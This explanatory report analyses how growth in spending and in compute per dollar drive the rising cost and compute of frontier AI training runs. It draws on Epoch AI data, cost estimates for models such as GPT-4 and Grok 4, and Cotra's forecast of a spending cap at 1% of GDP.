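# What drives the cost of the largest AI training runs: willingness to spend and compute efficiency

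## What a training run costs, and how budgets and efficiency multiply

A training run turns a neural network, which starts as a set of random numbers called parameters, into a working AI model. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network data, such as passages of text, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this cycle for weeks or months. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, carry out the largest runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the computation used in notable runs has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010.

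Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

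Training compute is this total for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count both pre-training, in which the model learns from most of the data, and post-training, the later rounds that make it usable for customers.

Developers pay for more training compute because it has kept improving their models. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's error falls along a regular curve as its training compute rises. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses compute as its core input on the grounds that few other factors predict progress as well, after adjusting for better software. Compute alone is not enough, because a large run is also a hard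 engineering project, and a company that has the chips but lacks the engineers may get a poor model for its money.

### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

The accounting starts from an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

A training run's compute equals its budget multiplied by the FLOP it gets per dollar. This is true by definition, but it is useful because the two factors change for different reasons. Budgets depend on what developers expect to earn and what investors will lend them, while FLOP per dollar depends mostly on chip designers, chip factories and the engineers who keep the machines busy.

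Suppose a developer triples its budget every year and each dollar buys 50% more computation than the year before. Compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 a year, an increase of 350%. Tripling the budget alone would add 200% and the cheaper computation alone would add 50%, for a sum of only 250%. The other 100 percentage points come from the extra dollars also buying computation at the better rate, so they cannot be credited to either factor alone.

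Logarithms remove the leftover because they turn multiplication into addition: ln 4.5 = ln 3 + ln 1.5, or 1.504 = 1.099 + 0.405. Spending accounts for ln 3 / ln 4.5, or about 73%, of the growth, and FLOP per dollar accounts for the remaining 27%. The split is the same over any number of years, as long as the yearly rates hold. Epoch AI used this method to divide the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 among the number of chips, the length of runs and the speed of each chip. The number of chips contributed the most, about 40%.

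A log share describes growth without explaining it. If budgets in the example had stayed flat, compute would have grown by a factor of 1.5 a year only if chips had still improved just as fast. That is doubtful, because developers' spending on chips also pays for the design of the next generation.

### What better algorithms add

Better algorithms enter one step later. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and researchers fold it into a second identity:

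effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If a new training method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The chips still perform 10²⁵ operations, but a given result requires fewer of them.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two ways a developer can use such a gain. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to achieve the same result. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The "performance effect" is that developers can train a better model on the same budget. Better algorithms may also lead developers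 to spend more or less.

Each factor's share of the growth depends on which factors are counted. If algorithmic efficiency in the example also triples each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and spending's share drops from 73% to 42% even though spending grows as fast as before. A claim that spending "drives most of the growth" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the growth is in training compute or effective compute.

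An early estimate shows how uncertain the algorithmic factor can be. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, based on a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The remaining 300,000-fold came from actual FLOP, so algorithms accounted for about a fifth of the growth in log terms. But the 25-fold figure came from a narrow domain, and the paper gave reasons why the gain for new capabilities might be 100-fold or more. At 100-fold, algorithms' share would be a little over a quarter.

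Multiplying budgets by efficiency also simplifies by treating an algorithmic gain as the same factor at every scale, whereas some methods might help large runs more than small ones. Pilz and colleagues avoid this assumption by using two functions in sequence, one from dollars to operations and another from operations to performance, without specifying the shape of either. This is safer, but it doesn't give a single growth rate to compare with budget growth.

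### What sits inside FLOP per dollar

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that, turned round, shows the parts:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price of one chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, the chip used for many frontier models from 2023 to 2025, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. At 35% utilisation and $2.50 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

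Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so the share is well below one. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Doubling utilisation raises FLOP per dollar as much as halving the price of the hardware.

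Faster AI chips have also become more expensive, so crediting all growth in chip speed to efficiency counts some spending as hardware progress. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the newer chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. These figures imply that the H100 is about a hundred times as fast at six times the price. On a log scale, the price increase is about two-fifths as large as the speed increase.

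Number format is how a chip represents each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic less precise but faster, with half the bits giving roughly twice the throughput. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. The shift also complicates measurement. To track AI chips' performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain, though a plain FLOP count would show a doubling.

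With those four things fixed, extra money can buy only more chip-hours, through either more chips or more time on them. Time reaches its limit first, at about nine months by Epoch AI's estimate, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a longer run. Beyond that point, a bigger budget has to buy a bigger cluster.

### Four things that people call the cost

Published figures for the "cost" of one model can differ by a factor of ten or more and all be correct, because the word covers four quantities. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s shows how they differ. Its owner bought the chips in 2024 at $28,000 each, Epoch AI's price for that year. Training one model on them for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, the run performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

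**Buying the cluster.** The chips alone cost $280 million. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by about 1.64 to include the servers and by a further 1.23 to include the network between them. A newcomer therefore has to raise roughly $565 million, excluding the cost of a building.

The cluster still exists after the 100-day run, so it would be odd to charge one model for all of it. Cottier and colleagues instead charge the run for the value the hardware loses during it. AI chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and the paper sets the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% of the price after twelve months. For the hypothetical cluster, the loss during the run is about $50 million. Electricity adds some $2 million if each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The total of about $52 million is the training-run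 cost in the strict sense, meaning the final run's share of the hardware cost plus its energy. If the same chips had already spent a year on other work, the hardware part would be $36 million for the same model and the same FLOP.

A developer without a cluster pays a cloud company by the hour. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 24 million chip-hours cost between $36 million and $72 million. In data up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found a wider gap between renting and owning, with costs based on cloud prices averaging about twice the amortised cost. Rental prices also move with demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a rise of about 30% during 2026, which makes a run more expensive for a developer that rents, even on the same chips.

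**The whole development budget.** Before the final run, a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models, and for the staff who design them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost in the four cases they examined. Denain and Wu look at entire companies and find that final runs took a smaller share, about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese firms, Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a company's research budget also covers basic research and models that it never releases.

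The differences are just as large for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final run cost $40 million. For models trained on chips that are for sale, they say the true amortised cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. Growth rates are more reliable than the individual cost estimates, because an error that inflates every year's figure by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

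Whether the amortised cost or the purchase price matters depends on how a developer gets more compute. Running a cluster it already owns for longer raises the amortised cost but requires no new purchase. To get ten times the compute in the same number of days, on the same kind of chip, it needs a cluster ten times as large, and whether anyone can finance that cluster depends on the purchase price.

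### Willingness to spend, and the budget ceiling

Willingness to spend is the most that a developer or a state would pay for the computation in one training run. It can't be estimated from chips and prices, as past spending can, and what a developer actually paid is only a lower bound on it. The developer may have been willing to pay more but found no more chips for sale (leaders of most major AI companies have said that they want more than they can get), or it may have preferred to spend the money on experiments or serving customers. Willingness to spend also differs from ability to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, so outside capital has to cover the difference.

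Training budgets have grown far faster than the economy that funds them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised cost of frontier runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016, while the world economy grows by a few percent a year. Budgets cannot outpace the economy indefinitely. A $1 billion budget that tripled every year would reach $81 billion after four years and $177 trillion after eleven, more than the world now produces in a year.

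A budget ceiling lies somewhere below that, the level beyond which the leading developer's training budget cannot grow faster than the economy that funds it. The leading developer is whichever company, consortium or state can pay for the largest run at the time. Once at the ceiling, its budget can still grow as fast as the economy, including when economic growth speeds up.

How close the ceiling is depends partly on which cost is meant. Companies' annual capital expenditure on AI, which covers chips and data centres for all purposes, was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. A single final run accounts for a small share of that, so its budget could grow for a while by taking a larger share. Once the leading labs have most of the world's AI chips, however, quadrupling their compute each year would require total capital expenditure to more than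 double annually, and Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

In the example above, if the budget grows by 3% a year instead of tripling, training compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 4.5. It is unclear when the leading developer's budget growth will have to slow in this way, and whether better chips, better algorithms or a faster-growing economy could make up for it.

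## What the cost record shows about budgets and hardware

Researchers measured growth in training compute several years before they measured growth in its cost. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. The 300,000-fold rise described earlier is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at that pace.

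Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues gathered more models for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that training compute grew much more slowly, about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, or a doubling every six months. Epoch AI later tripled the number of compute estimates, extended the data to May 2024 and found nearly the same rate for notable models, 4.1× a year (90% confidence interval 3.7× to 4.6×).

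Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Amodei and Hernandez's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go and that used most of its compute to simulate games. In Epoch AI's data on frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest at their release, including AlphaGo Zero and its sister system AlphaGo Master lowers the estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year.

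By either measure, growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. This may be because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, the earlier elevenfold growth was a one-time catch-up and a poor guide to the growth that budgets can sustain.

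The training compute of the largest language models kept growing at about 5× a year after mid-2020, and a simple extrapolation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports that figure. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4× a year from there, the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5× a year it would have taken 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵, which is between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures updated in November 2026, still gives 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

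### Three ways to cost a training run

Converting these operations into dollars requires knowing which chips a developer used, for how long, and at what price. Cottier and colleagues started with 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had compute estimates and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked among the ten largest on release. Their 142 price records covered 24 kinds of hardware and included 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices.

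The preferred measure, the amortised cost explained earlier, grew 2.4× a year, doubling about every nine months. Individual models scatter widely around this trend, and release date accounts for only 58% of the variation in log cost.

The interval around 2.4× differs between versions of the paper. Cottier and colleagues first used 45 models and gave a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. The current version uses 41 models and gives a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. It excludes fine-tuned copies of models already on the list, which may explain why it has four fewer models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a short summary of the study, still gives the older interval.

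The least certain inputs are the values assigned to Google's own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which have no purchase price because Google does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated one value from manufacturing costs and another from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean. For the TPU v4, the two values were about $2,200 and $12,100, and the mean was about $5,200. Leaving out every model trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to 3.0× a year, with an interval of 2.4× to 3.7×, so the headline rate depends a good deal on chip values that nobody outside Google knows.

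The rental method is simpler, pricing each chip-hour at what a cloud company charged when the model came out. Cottier and colleagues used the provider that each developer most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. This method gives cost growth of 2.5× a year. They think the rental figures, about twice the amortised ones, are too high for frontier models, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The close match between the two growth rates supports the price estimates more than the chip-hour estimates, which both methods share.

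A third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it only to GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which are too few models to show a trend. They counted the contributors each developer named, guessed how much of their time went into the model (a median of 20%, except for Gemini) and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including company shares. As mentioned earlier, staff made up 29–49% of development cost, while hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without the shares, staff made up between a fifth and a third of the cost.

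Staff costs seem to have grown roughly in step with hardware costs. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, while staff's share of the cost changed little. The 49% staff share for Gemini Ultra is probably too high for a typical frontier model, because Google named 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little work on the model, and Google's chips were cheap.

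Excluding staff, chips account for an average of 44% of the cost of the final training run, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. A 20% fall in chip prices alone would therefore make a run only about 9% cheaper.

In the same study, the purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5× a year, which is faster than expected. Longer training runs raise the amortised cost but not the purchase price, so the amortised cost should grow faster. Using an estimate that training times grew 1.2× a year, Cottier and colleagues calculate that purchase costs should have grown only 2× a year. They attribute the mismatch to different models appearing in each analysis. A difference of a few tenths between two of these growth rates probably means little.

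### What individual runs have cost

Epoch AI keeps a table of costs for final training runs, amortised over the training period and expressed in 2023 dollars. The selection below adds compute per dollar, calculated by dividing each run's estimated compute by its estimated cost.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
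| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ |

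FLOP per dollar does not rise smoothly from one model to the next. Gemini Ultra used more than twice the compute of GPT-4 but cost less. Google pays no chipmaker's markup on its TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips had lost more than half their value by the time Google trained the model. They consider their cost estimates for TPU models accurate only to within a factor of five.

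Grok 4 is the most expensive run in the table and, as of December 2026, the newest. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate starts from 246 million H100-hours, which it inferred from xAI's disclosures about the previous model and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Renting those hours at roughly $2 each would cost about $490 million. Adding depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, also gives about $490 million.

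So the twofold gap between the costs of renting and owning chips, which Cottier and colleagues found in data up to 2023, has disappeared for this model. But the agreement is a check only on the price of a chip-hour. The number of hours comes from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Together, the estimates of hours and FLOP imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on similar chips. Either xAI used a faster 8-bit format for much of the work, or one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

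OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, is not in the table, but Epoch AI has estimated the inputs to its cost. OpenAI probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, although all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

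Both models look expensive against the older trend. At that trend's growth rate of 2.4× a year, the cost of a run would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $300 million in July 2025 and $1 billion around the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost well over $300 million, and the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 3× a year. Some in the industry expected an even faster rise. Cottier and colleagues cite a claim by Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, that a developer would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

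### How the growth divides between spending and hardware

Epoch AI's headline figure for the growth of training costs is now 3.5× a year. It has not fully replaced the old one, since the cost table still carried 2.4× in December 2026. With compute growing at 5× a year, the newer figure gives a simple split:

FLOP per dollar: 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43× a year

spending's share of log growth: ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 1.253 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 78%

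On these numbers, growth in spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute, and growth in FLOP per dollar accounts for the other 22%. With cost growth fixed at 3.5×, spending's share falls from 90% to 70% as compute growth goes from 4× to 6×, the two ends of its interval.

A bigger problem is that Epoch AI gives no method or interval for the 3.5×. The same page says AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing the 5× growth in compute by 1.49 gives about 3.4×, so someone could have arrived at roughly 3.5× without any cost data. If Epoch AI derived the figure that way, the 78% would be circular, because it would only restate the hardware trend.

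The costs of individual models provide a partial check. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost 250-fold in just over five years. Per year, compute grew 4.2×, cost 2.9× and FLOP per dollar 1.4×, so spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute. Starting from GPT-4 instead, the share is 80%. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the cost of GPT-3 is a rounded $2 million, but these shares don't depend on the unexplained 3.5×.

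If the 5× annual growth in compute is combined with the older 2.4× growth in cost, spending's share drops to 54%, and the implied growth in FLOP per dollar is 2.1× a year, much faster than the measured improvement in chips. Some of that gain might be real, because developers moved to shorter number formats over the period and the cost data includes Google's cheap TPUs. More likely, the two rates aren't comparable, because the cost series covers all kinds of AI model from 2016 to 2023, including game-playing systems, while the 5× is for language models since 2020.

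Increased spending seems to account for around three-quarters of the growth in training compute, though the true share could be a good deal higher or lower. This estimate also fits the longer record, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

### Chips, speed and time

The split by physical causes mentioned earlier looks quite different. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018.

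| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The shortfall comes from missing data, because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, which would account for some 7% of the growth, but only 22 models had usable figures. The number of chips accounts for a larger share of the growth, 48%, among the five largest models at any time than among the ten largest.

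The physical and financial accounts divide the growth in compute differently, so chip speed can't be equated with hardware progress, or the other 73% with spending, even though 73% is close to the shares above. Suppose a developer replaces 10,000 chips with 10,000 newer ones that are three times as fast and cost twice as much. In the physical account, chip speed explains the whole increase in compute. In the financial account, the budget has doubled and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, so spending explains 63% of the increase. The physical account describes the machine the developer had to build, including how many chips it had to connect and power. The financial account is the relevant one for judging what happens when budgets stop growing.

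Longer runs further complicate the comparison. They account for about a third of the growth since 2018. The amortised figures count them as spending, although they did not require anyone to raise money for a larger cluster. This source of growth cannot continue for long because run length is limited.

The physical figures also show how easily data sets can conflict. Chip-hours grew 2.6× a year as runs used more chips and lasted longer. For costs to have grown 3.5× a year, the price of a chip-hour would have had to rise about 35% a year. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, so FLOP per dollar would have barely improved, which contradicts the 1.43× annual improvement given above. The 3.5× figure is consistent only with the faster compute trend of 5× a year.

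### When a bigger budget does not mean a bigger run

A developer can also raise its budget while making its final training run smaller, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025. GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT had used more compute than its predecessor.

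The reason is post-training. Most language models used to take about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

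OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, training data and spare compute for experiments, at a time when Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming. The cost of OpenAI's final training runs fell while its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the cost of final runs alone would have been a misleading measure of its willingness to spend.

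Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further increase would then add substantially to the total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The cost table has no GPT-6 entry to check this prediction against.

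GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it looks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant more than fifty times. Epoch AI's explanation is that the models trained with the most compute are not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was trained at large scale but did not clearly beat its rivals. The 5× trend describes the largest runs, and the compute used for the typical leading model has grown more slowly. A run's compute is also becoming harder to define, since a developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count towards both.

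The record is thin for recent years. Epoch AI's cost table includes no OpenAI model after GPT-4, no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, and no Anthropic models. Its only entry for 2025 is Grok 4. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known run, although growth of 5× a year would by then have produced one of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers probably no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs, but a real slowdown would leave the same gap in the data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That would pay for about twenty runs at Grok 4's cost, but company accounts like this don't settle the question because the total is not broken down by run.

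## The view that budgets stop at a fixed share of GDP

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* that the largest AI training run would never cost more than 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

The cap is a small part of Cotra's estimate of when a developer could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report divides her method into two halves. In the first, Cotra estimated how much training compute such a model would need, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Her central estimates range from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on the comparison. In the second, she projected how much compute the biggest budget could buy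 in each year from 2025 to 2100, which doesn't depend on the biological comparisons.

### Cotra's inputs

Cotra published a spreadsheet with the report so that readers could enter their own values. Hers, in 2020 dollars, were these:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost from 2025 | 2 years (2.5 in some accounts) |
| Cap on the cost of one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
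| Growth of that economy | 3% a year |
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years |
| Most compute a dollar can ever buy | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Cotra's 2020 forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was bold for its time. Rose Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasoning at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The forecast required developers to double their spending on the largest run about every six months, which Cotra thought they were already doing. Companies such as Google could afford this, and she expected enthusiasm for deep learning to lead several of them to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run before the models earned much. She also suspected that the biggest runs were secret. She guessed that the largest unreleased model at the time had cost $2 million to $8 million, two to eight times as much as AlphaStar, DeepMind's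 system for playing the video game StarCraft II.

For years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much a company could raise instead of extrapolating. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth roughly ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and she thought one could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project as promising as a transformative model, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving, so by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single project.

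Most of that money would not go to the final run. Cotra guessed that a whole project, with its salaries, data and smaller experiments, costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. She settled on $100 billion for the run itself in 2040. The doubling time follows from the two endpoints:

15 years × ln 2 ÷ ln (100 ÷ 1) ≈ 2.3 years

Cotra rounded this to "about two years". Epoch AI also uses two years, but Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the value in the model, and Cotra gave feedback on both texts. Two years is better supported as her figure because she derives it in the report, while 2.5 years has no separate derivation. Hadshar explains the 2.5 years with the same two-year estimate, followed by a slowdown as spending nears the cap, so it makes more sense as an average over a longer period than as a starting rate. The largest run in 2040 would cost $181 billion if spending doubled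 every two years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years, compared with the $100 billion Cotra had in mind.

Cotra's price forecast was a compromise between two trends. Between 2008 and 2018, compute performance per dollar doubled about every 3.5 years. It had grown faster in earlier decades, and that faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. Nvidia's A100 chip, new in 2020, also looked closer to a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years. Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years, so in her forecast a dollar buys 1.32 times as much compute each year.

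Cotra could name the source of part of the price decline she forecast. She expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about six times, threefold from moving data around less and twofold from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. At her forecast rate, that accounts for six and a half years of falling prices. Later progress would have to come from unforeseen improvements to silicon or from exotic hardware such as optical computers. She assumed prices would stop falling after a drop of about six orders of magnitude, when a run the size of Grok 4 would cost $500. She did not consult hardware experts, and she called the price forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

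### Where the 1% comes from

Cotra based the cap on two US government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, an average of 0.34% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four most expensive years, an average of 0.9% a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a February 2022 review of Cotra's report, puts the Manhattan Project at about 0.5% of GDP at its height.

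A cap of 1% therefore looks like Apollo's figure rounded up, but it is on the generous side of what the precedents support, because a training run is only part of a project. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, a run at the cap belongs to a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is between the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo. At the same ratios, a project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project could pay for a final run of 0.17% to 0.85% of GDP, and one that matched Apollo could pay for a run of 0.36% to 1.8%. Cotra presented 1% as a maximum, for a developer that believes it is about to train a transformative model.

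Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also treats 1% of American GDP, or $233 billion in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of a run. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI took such a programme to mean that the government would pool private companies' chips and raise total investment in compute to the peak GDP share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This applies the precedents more strictly than Cotra did, because the share has to cover all the compute and not just one run.

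Cotra considered tying the cap to world output instead. The largest AI companies sell and raise money worldwide, which suggests that the United States is too small a base. But whenever she used world output, she wanted to lower the percentage, because people coordinate less well across the world than within a nation-sized group, even one that isn't literally a nation. National GDP also gave her more precedents, since no project on the scale of Apollo has ever drawn on the whole world economy. She said she was quite uncertain about the choice.

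### When budgets reach the ceiling

The date of the ceiling follows from these inputs. Suppose the largest run costs C today and its cost grows by a factor g each year. The economy has a GDP of Y and grows by a factor h, and the cap is a share s of GDP. After T years, the run costs C × gᵀ and the cap is s × Y × hᵀ. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives:

T = ln(s × Y ÷ C) ÷ (ln g − ln h)

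The numerator is the distance between today's cost and the cap, and the denominator is the speed at which the budget closes that distance. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, which growth of 3% a year turns into about $24 trillion by 2025, so the cap starts at $240 billion. With a two-year doubling, g is √2, or 1.414:

T = ln 240 ÷ (0.347 − 0.030) = 5.48 ÷ 0.317 ≈ 17 years

The largest run then reaches the ceiling in 2042, at a cost of about $400 billion. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the denominator falls to 0.248 and the largest run takes 22 years to reach the ceiling, in 2047.

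Until 2042, training compute grows by 1.414 × 1.32, or about 1.87× a year. After that, growth drops to 1.03 × 1.32, or about 1.36× a year. In the log accounting from the start of this report, spending's share of the growth falls from 56% to about 10%.

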